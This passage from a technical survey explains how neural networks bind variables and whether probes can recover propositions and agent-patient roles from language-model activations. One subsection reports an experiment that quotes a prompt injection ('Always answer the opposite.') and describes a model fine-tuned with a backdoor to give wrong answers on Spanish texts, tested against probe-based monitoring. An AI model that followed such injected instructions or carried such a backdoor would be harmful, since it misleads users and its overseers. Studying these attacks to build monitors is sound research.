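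Newer models trained in the usual way still have the problem. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tests Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, and compares the usual training with methods in which the model also fills in blanks. BERT-Large is an older model that reads in both directions.

| Model and training | Reversed facts about fictional celebrities | Reversed comparisons between nonsense words |
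|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B, usual training | near 0% | near 0% |
| Gemma-3 4B, with blanks to fill in | 45.0% | 16.7% |
| BERT-Large, with blanks to fill in | 86.4% | 60.2% |
| Either model with blanks, but never for the first item | 0% | 0% |

As the last row shows, a model learns to get from B to A only if its training sometimes hides A and requires the model to predict it. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that even then, the internal representations of "A is B" and its reverse remained far apart. In Gemma, a linear probe could not distinguish the step from a fact to its own reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. The models seem to have stored two facts where a person would have one. A linear probe could miss a more complicated link, but on this evidence the behaviour improved without a shared representation. Someone reading such a model's stored knowledge would have to check each direction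 separately.

### How a network learns to use variables

Several groups have trained small networks from scratch to see when general bindings appear. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) used 17-line programs. A program might contain k=2, j=k and w=j, scattered among irrelevant lines. To give the value of w, the network has to follow the chain from w to j to k to 2.

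For the first 800 training steps, the network guessed digits at random and got about 12% right. Accuracy then jumped to 56%. By then the network had mostly learned that the answer tends to be on the first or second line, which could be mistaken for half-learned binding. Much later in training, accuracy rose above 99% for chains of every length.

Wu and colleagues traced the final method by changing the digit at the start of a chain in a copy of the program, then transplanting activations from the copy one position at a time. The digit moved along the chain from line to line. The network kept variable names and digits in separate subspaces. Swapping only the contents of the name subspace produced the expected answer in 87% of cases, and swapping only the contents of the digit subspace did so in 92%. One attention head handled two different steps of the chain, which suggests that the steps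 share a format.

When the answer was on the first line, though, the network still used the old shortcut in most cases, sending the answer straight to the end without following the chain. It also seemed to track only the variables it needed for the question. A probe for the value of every variable would find gaps, but these would not mean that the network was bad at binding.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found something like variables in Llama3-70B, which nobody had trained for the purpose. They showed it two short sequences of arbitrary words and the start of a third, such as "cat dog cat", "tree cup tree", "pen lamp". The pattern here is ABA, so the next word is "pen", whereas in an ABB pattern it would be "lamp". The model was right 95% of the time. Because the words were arbitrary, it couldn't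 rely on which ones usually go together.

According to Yang and colleagues, the model does this in three stages. Attention heads in the early layers compare the words in each example and mark the last one as an A or a B. Heads in the middle layers predict that an A comes next. Later heads find the word that is the A in the unfinished pattern. To test the mark separately from the word, the researchers transplanted activations between prompts in which the same word was an A in one and a B in the other, and the model's preference shifted accordingly. Disabling the heads most involved in any one stage soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers started with the least involved heads, they had to disable almost all of them to get the same result.

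The marks are not completely abstract, because the early and middle heads' outputs still contain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models reason better about some subjects than others. It may also be a mild form of what happened with yellow discs.

### When does a correct answer rest on a variable?

Li and Webb, whose small networks also learned to bind entities to attributes, used a shorter version of the pattern task to find out what makes such variables appear. Their prompts have five tokens, and the third determines the rule. In "lamp cup lamp pen hat", the third token repeats the first, so the rule is ABA and the answer is "pen". In "lamp cup cup pen hat", it repeats the second, so the rule is ABB and the answer is "hat".

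Li and Webb averaged the activation at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and did the same for 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. As with Feng and Steinhardt's tags, subtracting one average from the other should leave only the difference between being an A and being a B. They then took ABA prompts with new tokens and changed the activation in every layer:

new activation = old activation − average for ABA + average for ABB

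If the network uses an abstract role, it should now answer "hat" to the first prompt, even though the text still follows ABA. The flip rate is the share of prompts where the answer changes to the one the other rule would give.

| What Li and Webb varied | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
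| Tokens that appear in only one role | near 0% if all do | 98% if none do |
| Size of the vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | close to 100% from 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with two | 95% with ten |

The first row is the least surprising. Networks trained on only 200 examples memorized them and failed the ordinary test too, so there was no reason to think they had learned a rule.

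In the second row's extreme case, half the tokens appeared in training only as an A and the other half only as a B, so the network could learn which token goes with which role and ignore the pattern. It still scored close to 100% on new prompts of the same kind. But Li and Webb measured the flip rates in this row on prompts that reversed the roles, where the network's ordinary accuracy also dropped. The near-perfect score and the near-zero flip rate therefore come from different prompts.

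The vocabulary results avoid this problem. With 100 tokens and two rules, a network answered new prompts correctly but had a flip rate of 5% on prompts of the same kind. Its behaviour looked systematic but didn't depend on the abstract role. Li and Webb took these measurements when the networks first became accurate. When they kept training the networks with small vocabularies, the flip rate eventually rose sharply in those too, long after accuracy had reached its maximum.

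Making the transformer larger did not help. With 50 tokens, a transformer with two layers had a flip rate of 96% by the time it became accurate, and one with twelve layers had 0%. Li and Webb think the small network lacked the capacity to learn the shortcut.

Attention was unnecessary here too. A plain network without it reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, although it took about twice as many training steps. Its flip rate also fell in the same way when more tokens were tied to one role. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks need a special architecture to have variables.

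A flip under this intervention doesn't necessarily show binding, because with only two rules, "this token is an A" and "the rule is ABA" amount to the same information. The network could be storing the rule without attaching a role to the token. A stored rule would still be abstract, but it wouldn't be a binding.

Li and Webb also trained a linear probe on ABA prompts and tested it on ABB prompts. The last two tokens were always the same pair, say "pen" and "hat", in either order. On ABA prompts, "pen" is the right answer whenever it is the A, so a probe that detects its role can't be distinguished from one that detects the answer. On ABB prompts they can be distinguished, because the right answer is the B. In the first five layers, the probe had learned to detect the role and was wrong about the answer every time. From layer 7 on, it had learned to detect the answer instead of the role.

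### Proofs that a computer checks

Formal mathematics provides the strongest evidence on the other side. AI systems in 2026 write very long proofs in languages such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. These proofs are full of bindings. For whole numbers, it is true that for every x there is a y greater than x, but false that there is a y greater than every x, even though both statements use the same pieces. A proof that uses x where it needs y will usually fail the check, and a proof of a new theorem can't consist of memorized combinations. Neural networks can therefore evidently keep track of a great many bindings in arrangements they have never seen.

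It is harder to say how reliably the model binds without help, because the checker removes mistakes. Suppose a model gets the variables right on 99% of lines, and its errors are independent. Its chance of writing a correct 1,000-line proof on the first attempt is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If a checker points out the bad lines, the model has to redo about ten of them, and the finished proof is as good as one from a model that makes no mistakes. In Vegner and colleagues' terms, the systematic behaviour belongs to the model and the checker together.

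The checker also has no access to the problem's intended meaning. If a system formalizes "the doctor treated the nurse" as "the nurse treated the doctor", it can still produce valid proofs of what follows from the wrong statement.

A finished proof is evidence of almost nothing about how the model's activations represent bindings. The proof's variables have names, and the model can look back at them whenever it needs to. It might use tags, pointers or simple matching of names, and it might represent a binding only while writing the line that depends on it. A probe at the wrong token could then find nothing even though the proof was flawless. To find out, researchers would need to run an experiment like Li and Webb's on a model that writes proofs, swapping the activations of two variables partway through a line and checking whether the rest of the line uses the wrong one.

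## Can probes assemble whole propositions?

Li, Nye and Andreas used probes to check whole propositions in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), two years before Feng and Steinhardt described binding IDs. They studied two older transformers, BART and T5, on two kinds of text. One kind lists the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other is a log of a text adventure game in which a player explores rooms and handles objects.

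Such texts change facts without stating them. When the player takes a key from a chest that holds nothing else, the chest becomes empty. A probe that recovers this has found something that isn't written in the text.

### Checking a proposition that someone supplies

To test whether the chest contains the key, for example, Li and colleagues turn contains(chest, key) into a plain sentence, run it through the same language model, and average the activations to get a vector for the proposition. They get a second vector by averaging the activations at the words for the chest and the key in the game log. A small classifier compares the two vectors and labels the proposition true, false or unknown. The "unknown" label is necessary because the player may not have opened the chest yet.

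With T5, the probe labelled every proposition correctly for 96.9% of the entities and pairs of entities in the game, and for 75.5% of the beakers. These figures overstate the probe's success, since guessing each entity's most common state in the game without reading the text gave 81.8%. A stricter measure counts a text as correct only if the probe labels every proposition about it correctly. By this measure, the probe was right for 53.8% of game logs and 14.3% of beaker texts, compared with 1.8% and 0% for guessing, and 11.3% and 0.4% for a probe on an untrained network. The trained models therefore did contain information about the situations the texts described.

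Li and colleagues could also read facts about one object in the game from mentions of a different object, and T5's accuracy per entity fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%. Later work is less encouraging. The 2022 thesis *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* tested what such models predict rather than what a probe can decode, and concluded that they either fail to capture the state of the world or don't use it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-70B, the activation at the final token does not consistently contain the state of all the boxes in a text. A probe for the full state would have to combine information from several tokens.

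Li and colleagues' probe can only evaluate propositions that someone supplies. If the player hides the key in a shoe and nobody thought to test contains(shoe, key), the probe will never detect it. Chalmers makes this objection to standard probes in general. They don't use a proposition's structure, so they can't produce propositions that nobody anticipated, which a thought log would have to do.

In a small enough world, a computer could check every possible proposition one at a time. Feng and colleagues use a world with 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, in which a person can live in a country, like a food and have an occupation. That makes 60 × (16 + 41 + 14) = 4,260 possible propositions. With 10,000 people and 10,000 places, there would be 100 million propositions about where people live. A method that detects the parts separately needs only one direction in activation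 space for each name, country, food and occupation, or 131 in the small world. It can also report a pair that never occurred together in its training data.

### Finding the parts

Feng and colleagues begin with a domain probe for each of the four types of word. The country probe examines the activation at one token and outputs either a country or nothing. To build it, they average the activations for each country and subtract the average over all countries, which leaves a vector u for what is distinctive about that country. For an activation Z, the probe's output is

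the country i with the largest u_i · Z, if u_i · Z > h; otherwise nothing

Here u_i · Z is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and h is a threshold. Without the threshold, the probe would assign a country to every token, including "lives" and the full stop.

To build these averages, the researchers had to find which activations contained Laos, since they knew only that the text mentioned it. They estimated how much each activation contributed to the model's answer to a question about the country. The middle layers at the last token of the country's name contributed most, so they read all four domain probes at layer 20 of the model's 40.

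In "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", the domain probes find Alice, Bob, Laos and Peru. They would find the same four if Alice lived in Peru and Bob in Laos, so their output is still a bag of concepts.

### Erasing a binding and restoring it

The next step is to measure which tokens belong together. Feng and Steinhardt had measured how the two names' tags differ from each other, and how the two countries' tags differ from each other. They had not worked out how a name's tag relates to a country's, and a probe needs this relationship to match names with countries.

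Feng and colleagues erased the binding between tokens and searched for changes to the activations that would restore it. They expected the more obvious approach, fitting a measure that scores pairs of bound tokens highly, to capture only the tags that happened to occur in the training texts.

To erase it, they move the tags to their midpoint. If b(0) is the first name's tag and b(1) is the second's, they add half the difference to the first and subtract half from the second:

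b(0) + ½[b(1) − b(0)] = ½[b(0) + b(1)] = b(1) − ½[b(1) − b(0)]

Both names now have the same tag. After the same change to the countries, nothing links Alice to Laos rather than Peru, so the model has to guess.

Feng and colleagues then push the activations apart again along directions they choose. They add a vector x to the activations for the first name and subtract it from those for the second, and do the same to the two countries with a vector y. The binding strength F(x, y) is the probability that the model gives the correct country, averaged over the questions about Alice and Bob. Without these changes, F(0, 0) = 0.5. F rises above 0.5 if x and y work as matching tags, and falls below it if they link the names to the wrong countries, such as Alice to Peru.

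Pushing only the names should achieve nothing, because the two countries would still have the same tag. What matters is the joint effect of x and y, and a mixed second derivative measures exactly that:

H = ∂²F / ∂x∂y

Since x and y each have 5,120 numbers, H is a 5,120-by-5,120 grid. The entry in row i and column j gives the extra effect of nudging number i in the names and number j in the countries together. For small pushes, F(x, y) is roughly 0.5 + xᵀHy, where xᵀHy multiplies each entry of H by number i of x and number j of y, then adds the results.

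In a toy model with two numbers per activation, suppose H has 0.04 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Pushing both the names and the countries by (1, 0) gives F = 0.54, which partly restores the correct binding. Pushing the countries by (−1, 0) instead gives 0.46, a slight preference for the wrong pairs. Pushing the countries by (0, 1) leaves F at 0.50, because the second number does not affect binding.

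In a real model, the tags are spread over many numbers. Singular value decomposition finds the directions that carry them by writing H as a product, USVᵀ. Each column of U is a direction for names, the matching column of V is a direction for countries, and the matching entry in S measures how strongly pushes in these two directions combine to restore the binding. Feng and colleagues use the 50 strongest directions as their estimate of the binding subspace.

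They tested this estimate by swapping only those 50 dimensions between two names' activations. The model then exchanged the two people's countries. The swap also worked with a third person, although the researchers had calculated H from texts about two people. A rival method, which learns a subspace by training on swaps in two-person texts, could not swap the second person with the third. This supports their reason for not fitting the measure to examples.

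### From similarity to propositions

The similarity between two tokens s and t is

d(s, t) = Z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ Z_t

For each of the 50 directions, this formula measures how far each of the two activations extends along it, multiplies the two results, and weights the product by the square of the direction's strength. It then adds up the weighted products. The formula uses the activations at layer 15. It uses the names' directions, U, for the countries too, because Feng and colleagues hypothesize that a name and its country have the same tag at that layer and that the tags drift apart later. Their main support for this is that the finished probes work.

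The following made-up numbers use two directions, with strengths 2 and 1, so the weights are 4 and 1.

| | Along direction 1 | Along direction 2 | Similarity to Alice | Similarity to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | | |
| Bob | −0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| Laos | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.22 | −2.87 |
| Peru | −1.0 | 0.3 | −3.94 | 3.63 |

Laos's similarity to Alice, for example, is 4 × 0.8 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 3.22.

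The rest is a simple lookup. The name probe finds Alice and Bob in "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." The country probe finds Laos and Peru, and the food and occupation probes find nothing. For each country, the algorithm chooses the name with the highest similarity, so it pairs Laos with Alice and Peru with Bob. The output is LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

The algorithm outputs LivesIn because Laos is a country, and the only relation between a person and a country in this small world is that the person lives there. It has no step that detects this relation.

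### How well does it work?

The experiments used Tulu-2-13b and texts that each gave the country, occupation and favorite food of two people, for a total of six propositions. Feng and colleagues built the probes from texts that followed a fixed template. They then tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5-turbo had written from the same kind of facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. They chose the thresholds using a separate set of stories and translations, so these harder kinds of text were not completely new to the method.

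For comparison, they asked the model directly about each person and restricted its answers to the listed values. They scored both methods by exact match and by the Jaccard index. Exact match is the share of texts for which the output contains all six correct propositions and no others. The Jaccard index is the number of propositions in both the output and the correct list, divided by the number in either. If five of six propositions are right and the sixth has the wrong name, the index is 5/7, or 0.71.

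| Texts | Asking the model: exact match | Asking the model: Jaccard | Probes: exact match | Probes: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Templates, with prompt injection | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stories, with prompt injection | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, with prompt injection | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
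| Spanish stories, with backdoor | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

On ordinary texts, the probes' Jaccard index was within 10% of the score from asking the model. But on stories, the probes got all six propositions right only 55% of the time, compared with 93% for asking the model.

Most of this shortfall comes from errors in detecting words rather than in binding them. The domain probes found exactly the right names in 99% of stories, the right countries in 92%, the right occupations in 88% and the right foods in 85%. If these errors were independent, all four would be right in about 68% of stories, so even perfect binding could not have raised the exact match much above that. The same calculation for the Spanish texts gives about 35%, compared with an actual score of 26%.

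The similarity measure matters. When Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 directions with random ones, the Jaccard index on templates fell from 0.99 to 0.33. One would expect that score if the probes found all the right words but assigned half of them to the wrong person, because with three of six propositions correct, the predicted and true lists share three of nine distinct propositions. They also repeated the experiments on Llama-2-13b-chat, a close relative of Tulu, with mostly similar results.

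### When the model's answers are wrong

The prompt injection was the sentence "Always answer the opposite." at the start of the text. It made the model's answers much worse but barely changed the probes' output. This is a fairly easy test for the probes, because the instruction changes what the model should say without contradicting the text, and the model still needs to track where Alice lives to say the opposite. An injection that gave false facts about Alice would be more revealing, though it would be less clear what the probe should output.

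For the backdoor, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts. This is a better test, because a model can give wrong answers without keeping track of the right ones. The probes still had a Jaccard index of 0.68, down from 0.78, while the model's own answers scored zero. So the fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model answered and had left much of the correct information in place. But the probes' exact match was only 0.09, so they made at least one mistake in about nine texts out of ten. The fine-tuning may have changed the activations so that the probes no longer fit them, or it may have damaged the bindings themselves, and the scores don't show which.

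In these two tests, someone deliberately made the model answer badly. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, studied ordinary mistakes. They gave 16 open models lists of eight entities with a task for each, added random tokens, and asked for one entity's task. They also trained a linear probe to identify the right task from the activation at the end of the question. Fourteen models made enough mistakes to analyze. When these models were wrong, the probe was right about 32% of the time on average and 65% in the best case, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight listed tasks at random. When the researchers kept the list the same and asked about a different entity, the probe's output generally changed to that entity's task, so it wasn't just detecting which words were present.

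Two other papers report higher figures. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the same kind of probe was right in 73% of the cases that gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, got wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right value in up to about three quarters of errors on a similar task.

These findings support Feng and colleagues' idea that a model can represent the right binding and still give the wrong answer. But the probes in these studies learn from labelled answers and read a single answer after someone has asked a question, whereas a propositional probe has the harder task of finding the propositions before anyone asks. An average of 32% also means the probe was usually wrong when the model was. Ravulapalli and colleagues found that the probe did little better than chance on the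 model's errors when a later instruction overwrote a binding or when a binding held only within one part of the text. Real documents often contain corrections, so a monitor would regularly encounter overwritten bindings.

### The gender-bias test

Feng and colleagues' third test used texts like the one about the nurse and the CEO, with genders that either fit the stereotype or contradict it. This test needs only the similarity measure. The probe counts the CEO as female if "CEO" is closer to "female" than to "male" in the binding subspace. Random guessing would be right half the time.

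They showed the results only as a bar chart, so Dai and colleagues estimated the values from it to compare them with the results of their own method. Their method reads an entity's number from the grid of entities and relations they found in 2026.

| Method | Texts that fit the stereotype | Texts that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | about 1.00 | about 0.56 |
| Feng and colleagues' probe | about 0.93 | about 0.83 |
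| Dai and colleagues' grid | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The stereotype lowers the accuracy of the model's answers by about 44 percentage points, the older probe's by about 10 and the newer probe's by 1. Both probes used Tulu-2-13b and the same template, but the comparison favors the newer one because Dai and colleagues trained it on labelled texts that followed the test's template, with different people and places. Feng and colleagues calculated the older probe's directions from texts about names and countries, then applied them to occupations and genders.

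Still, the result bears on Feng and colleagues' suggestion that the bias affects the binding itself. If a better-trained probe recovers the correct binding from the same model 94% of the time, the activations must usually contain it. The older probe's errors may then be mostly noise, or the model may contain both a correct binding and a biased association, with each probe picking up a different mixture.

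The grid has its own weakness as a basis for monitoring, because its numbers are harder to recover reliably from documents unlike the training documents. Dai and colleagues found this when they tried the grid on Re-DocRED, a collection of real documents in which people have labelled the relations.

### Confusion over order

Feng and colleagues also checked whether their measure tracks binding or something that usually goes with it, such as closeness in the text. Accuracy did not change when they added a long description between Alice and her country, or when the text listed both names first and then both countries in the same order.

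The probe often failed when the order was reversed, for example when a text introduces Alice and Bob and then gives the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". It got both countries right in 44% of such texts. Random pairing would give 25%, and pairing the first name with the first country would give 0%, so the similarity measure seems to reflect partly the real binding and partly the order. This fits Dai and colleagues' earlier finding that the first person and the first object in a text share an ordering ID even when they are unrelated.

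In 78% of the failures, the algorithm assigned both countries to the same person. When the researchers required it to assign each person one country, its score rose to 76%. Such a rule helps only if the designer knows in advance that it holds. It would cause errors on a text in which Alice has two homes and Bob has none.

The model itself was also unreliable when information came in an unusual order. Given "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France", it tended to answer that both people were called Alice. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model's bindings partly depend on order, so the probe may be picking up a real error in the model.

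Texts with more people are harder too. With three people, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second from the third, even though swapping the 50 dimensions had worked for them. The researchers suspect that their subspace includes some directions unrelated to binding or leaves out some that are involved in it.

### Limits that come from the design

Several restrictions would remain even if every part of the probe worked perfectly. The vocabulary is closed, so the probe can't report that Alice lives in a seventeenth country until someone adds that country and collects activations for it. The probe can report unexpected combinations of words already in its vocabulary. Chalmers thinks the method goes some way towards solving the problem of unanticipated propositions, but he calls it suggestive and "far from open-ended".

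The algorithm infers the relation from the type of word. If the probes detect both words and the names and countries pair up as usual, it should therefore produce LivesIn(Alice, Laos) for "Alice lives in Laos", "Alice is suing Laos" and "Alice has never heard of Laos". The method worked in the experiments because every country in the texts was one where somebody lived.

The lookup also assigns each detected country to exactly one name. If Alice lives in Laos and the weather is bad in Peru, the algorithm still outputs that someone lives in Peru, because it picks the most similar name however low the similarity is. If Alice and Bob both live in Peru, it outputs only one of the two facts. Requiring a minimum similarity might fix the first problem, and allowing several names per country might fix the second, but each change would need a new threshold and would introduce new errors.

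The algorithm also cannot mark a proposition as false. "Alice does not live in Laos" contains the same name and country as "Alice lives in Laos", and the only proposition the algorithm can build from them is that Alice lives in Laos. Li and colleagues' older probe can label a proposition true, false or unknown. A combined system could use Feng and colleagues' method to generate propositions and something like the older probe to label them. It would also need some way to handle change, because after "Alice moved from Laos to Peru" the lookup would return both countries as her home.

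Feng and colleagues leave changes of state and the binding of fillers to roles for later work. Roles are a problem for the similarity formula as well as for the vocabulary, because the formula is symmetric and gives Alice and Laos the same score in either order. This does no harm when one must be a person and the other a country. In "the doctor treated the nurse", however, both are people, so a high similarity would show that they belong together but not who treated whom.

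### Reading the relation as well

Zhang and McCoy showed that probes for roles can also be built from parts. They approximated a network's activations with tensor products of fillers and roles, then calculated a linear probe's weights from that approximation instead of training the probe. For digit sequences and simple subject-verb-object sentences, the calculated probes were about as accurate as trained ones and failed at the same positions. The approximation uses the same filler vectors for every role, so a subject probe and an object probe can share most of their parts.

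Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, read the relation from the activations. Their probe converts each entity's activation into a point on a kind of map. The distance between two points indicates whether the entities are directly related, and the direction from one to the other indicates how. For example, "the ball is left of the plane" might put the plane one step east of the ball. Swapping the ball and the plane would reverse the direction, so the probe can represent which is on the left.

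They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with texts about spatial layouts, family trees, metro lines, the order of variables and interactions between people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship, the probe scored about 0.8 on whether two entities were related and between 0.5 and 0.7 on how they were related. Untrained networks scored close to 0. New ways of phrasing a relation lowered the scores only a little, but new names lowered them considerably. The probe also did worse with more entities. For interactions between people and for metro lines, adding two entities cut the score for the type of relation by more than half.

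This removes one of the restrictions on Feng and colleagues' probe but not the others. Diego-Simón and colleagues decide in advance which tokens are entities, add a list of the entities to the end of each text, and read the activations there. The map also cannot represent some states of affairs. If Ann follows Bob, Bob follows Carol and Carol follows Ann, three arrows pointing in the same direction would have to lead back to where they started, which is impossible on a flat map. A language model could represent all three relations and the probe would still be unable to map them.

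## Can probes tell who did what to whom?

Pairing people with countries is comparatively easy because each word's type determines its place in the proposition. But in "the tiger punched the panther", both nouns are animals, so their type doesn't show which one did the punching. The order of the nouns isn't enough either, since "the tiger was punched by the panther" also begins with the tiger but reverses the roles. The model has to combine word order with grammar, and the probe has to find the result.

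In many ordinary sentences, the words alone suggest who did what to whom. Anyone who sees "ball", "boy" and "kicked" can guess that the boy kicked the ball, and a probe can learn to make the same guess. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) note that earlier studies found information about agents and patients in language models' activations, but often used natural text in which such guesses work. In their own sentences, either participant could plausibly be the agent.

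### Older models and reversible sentences

Denning and colleagues studied BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon, all from 2023 or earlier. They compared sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" with a passive version that keeps the meaning, "the author was saved by the lawyer", and a version that swaps the roles, "the author saved the lawyer". In all four models, the original sentence's activation was closer to that of the swapped version than to that of the passive. People who rated such sentences judged the passive to be more similar to the original.

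So grammar affects these activations more than roles do. The roles could still be encoded in only a few of the hundreds or thousands of numbers in an activation. Denning and colleagues therefore trained linear classifiers to detect whether two sentences had the same roles or opposite ones. They used 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, including "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to", and tested each classifier on two constructions left out of its training. Accuracy was mostly below 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged about 0.63, but its score ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which constructions were tested.

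The attention heads did better, with the best reaching 0.79, but Denning and colleagues could test them only in BERT, which reads in both directions. In the best head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient in most constructions, wherever the two nouns appeared. Denning and colleagues conclude that word prediction teaches a model to work out roles, but that roles influence its activations only weakly.

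The classifier's task was harder than reading a role from one sentence, though, because it received only the difference between two activations. Suppose one number in each activation is 1 when the man is the agent and −1 when the woman is. Two sentences with the same roles then differ by 0, and two with opposite roles differ by 2 or −2, depending on the order of subtraction. A linear classifier has a single threshold, so it can't put 0 on one side and both 2 and −2 on the other. Unless the researchers always subtracted in the same order, a clear code for roles could have produced a mediocre score. Denning and colleagues also tried joining the two activations end to end, but a linear classifier has the same problem with the joined activations.

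### What the Jacobian lens reads

A safety monitor would ideally find the roles in a form that people can read, and the Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues at least produces words. To find out which words an activation tends to lead to, they examine the effect of small changes. If one nudges an activation in a middle layer slightly, the activations in the final layer change too, at the same token and at later ones. For small nudges, a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes this change. Gurnee and colleagues average the matrix over token positions and a thousand prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. The lens then skips the remaining layers and applies J instead:

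lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here h is the activation, norm rescales the result, W is the model's own matrix for scoring possible next tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In effect, each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in activation space.

There are more words than dimensions, so some combination of these directions could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few words at a time, usually no more than 25, and no negative weights. They call the set of activations one can build this way the J-space, and the point in it nearest to a given activation is that activation's J-space component. This component never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in activations, but it can have a large effect. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude has to say how many legs the animal that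 spins webs has. The lens shows "spider", and when the researchers replace the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer changes from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues average over many texts to separate a model's general disposition to say a word from how the model is using it in one text. Being the agent of a sentence is part of that particular use, so there is reason to expect the averaging to remove information about roles. They acknowledge that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how these concepts are bound, and leave open whether the model adds such structure.

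The J-space could still contain roles, because its words have weights. If "doctor" had a weight of 2 and "nurse" a weight of 1 whenever the doctor was the agent, a probe could read the roles from the weights even though the list of words never changed. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that the J-space is only meant to approximate the space in which the model thinks. If probes found no roles there, that would be stronger evidence that the lens is a poor monitor than that the model doesn't represent roles.

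A variant called the R-lens gives clearer results in early layers. *R-lens*, a 2026 post by Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia and Neel Nanda, presents it as a drop-in replacement that calculates the derivatives differently, so that fewer errors build up from layer to layer. When a prompt asks for the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens lists "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, while the original lens lists it only from layer 14. According to its creators, the R-lens still returns a ranked list of words, although Dawlah and colleagues describe it as identifying relations.

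### Doctors, nurses and the J-space

Dawlah and colleagues probed three open models for agent and patient roles: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only Gemma-3-27B-IT had further training to follow instructions. The sentences used three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) in four kinds of construction. Each family of four sentences covered every combination of a target person's role (agent or patient) and position (first or second). There were 50 families for each pair and construction, or 2,400 sentences per model. A probe can't succeed by word order alone, because the target is the agent equally often in each position.

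The table shows one family from their paper, with the doctor as the target, and the probabilities a model gave when asked who treated someone.

| Sentence | Doctor's role | "Doctor" | "Lawyer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Agent | 0.994 | under 0.001 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Agent | 0.995 | under 0.001 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Patient | 0.267 | 0.726 |
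| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Patient | 0.085 | 0.909 |

The model favored the right person every time, but with much lower confidence when the lawyer did the treating. Its associations with doctors seem to affect its answers even in a carefully balanced design.

Dawlah and colleagues trained linear probes to detect the target's role from activations about three quarters of the way through each model. They trained some probes on the whole activation, some on only its J-space component, which they built from up to 16 words, and others on the remainder after subtracting that component. For comparison, they also tried 16 random directions. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

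| What the probe read | Same pair, end of sentence | New pair, end of sentence | New pair, at the target's own token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.975 to 0.989 | 0.283 | 0.594 to 0.644 |
| Activation without its J-space component | 0.949 to 0.984 | 0.281 | 0.603 to 0.626 |
| 16 random directions | 0.589 to 0.643 | – | 0.575 to 0.713 |
| J-space component | 0.573 to 0.587 | 0.320 | 0.510 to 0.524 |

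Probes trained and tested on the same pair of people recovered the role almost perfectly from the whole activation and almost as well from the part that the lens discards. Probes on the J-space component did little better than guessing. They scored below probes on random directions in every model, but by only 0.016 in the two Gemma models. It is therefore safer to conclude only that the J-space contains no more information about roles than an arbitrary sample of the activation does.

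More flexible probes, which can multiply activation values together, also failed on the J-space. Dawlah and colleagues report that the result was stable across layers and random seeds. But several of their scores for these checks are around 0.32, which matches the test on new pairs and not the test on the same pair, so the checks provide little evidence about the first column.

### Why do the probes fail on new pairs?

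A probe can score 0.98 on doctors and nurses without detecting anything as general as "agent". The model might represent "doctor as agent" and "driver as agent" in unrelated directions, like the role-specific features that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought would become too numerous. Or the probe might have memorized patterns of wording specific to sentences about doctors and nurses. In either case, a probe trained on doctors, nurses, teachers and students should score about 0.5, which is chance, on drivers and passengers.

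Neither explanation fits a score of 0.283. Reversing all of that probe's answers would give 0.717, so the activations for the new pair do vary with the role, but mostly in the opposite direction from the one the probe learned. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to their probing setup, because the reversal appeared in everything they probed, not just in the J-space, but they don't identify what in the setup causes it.

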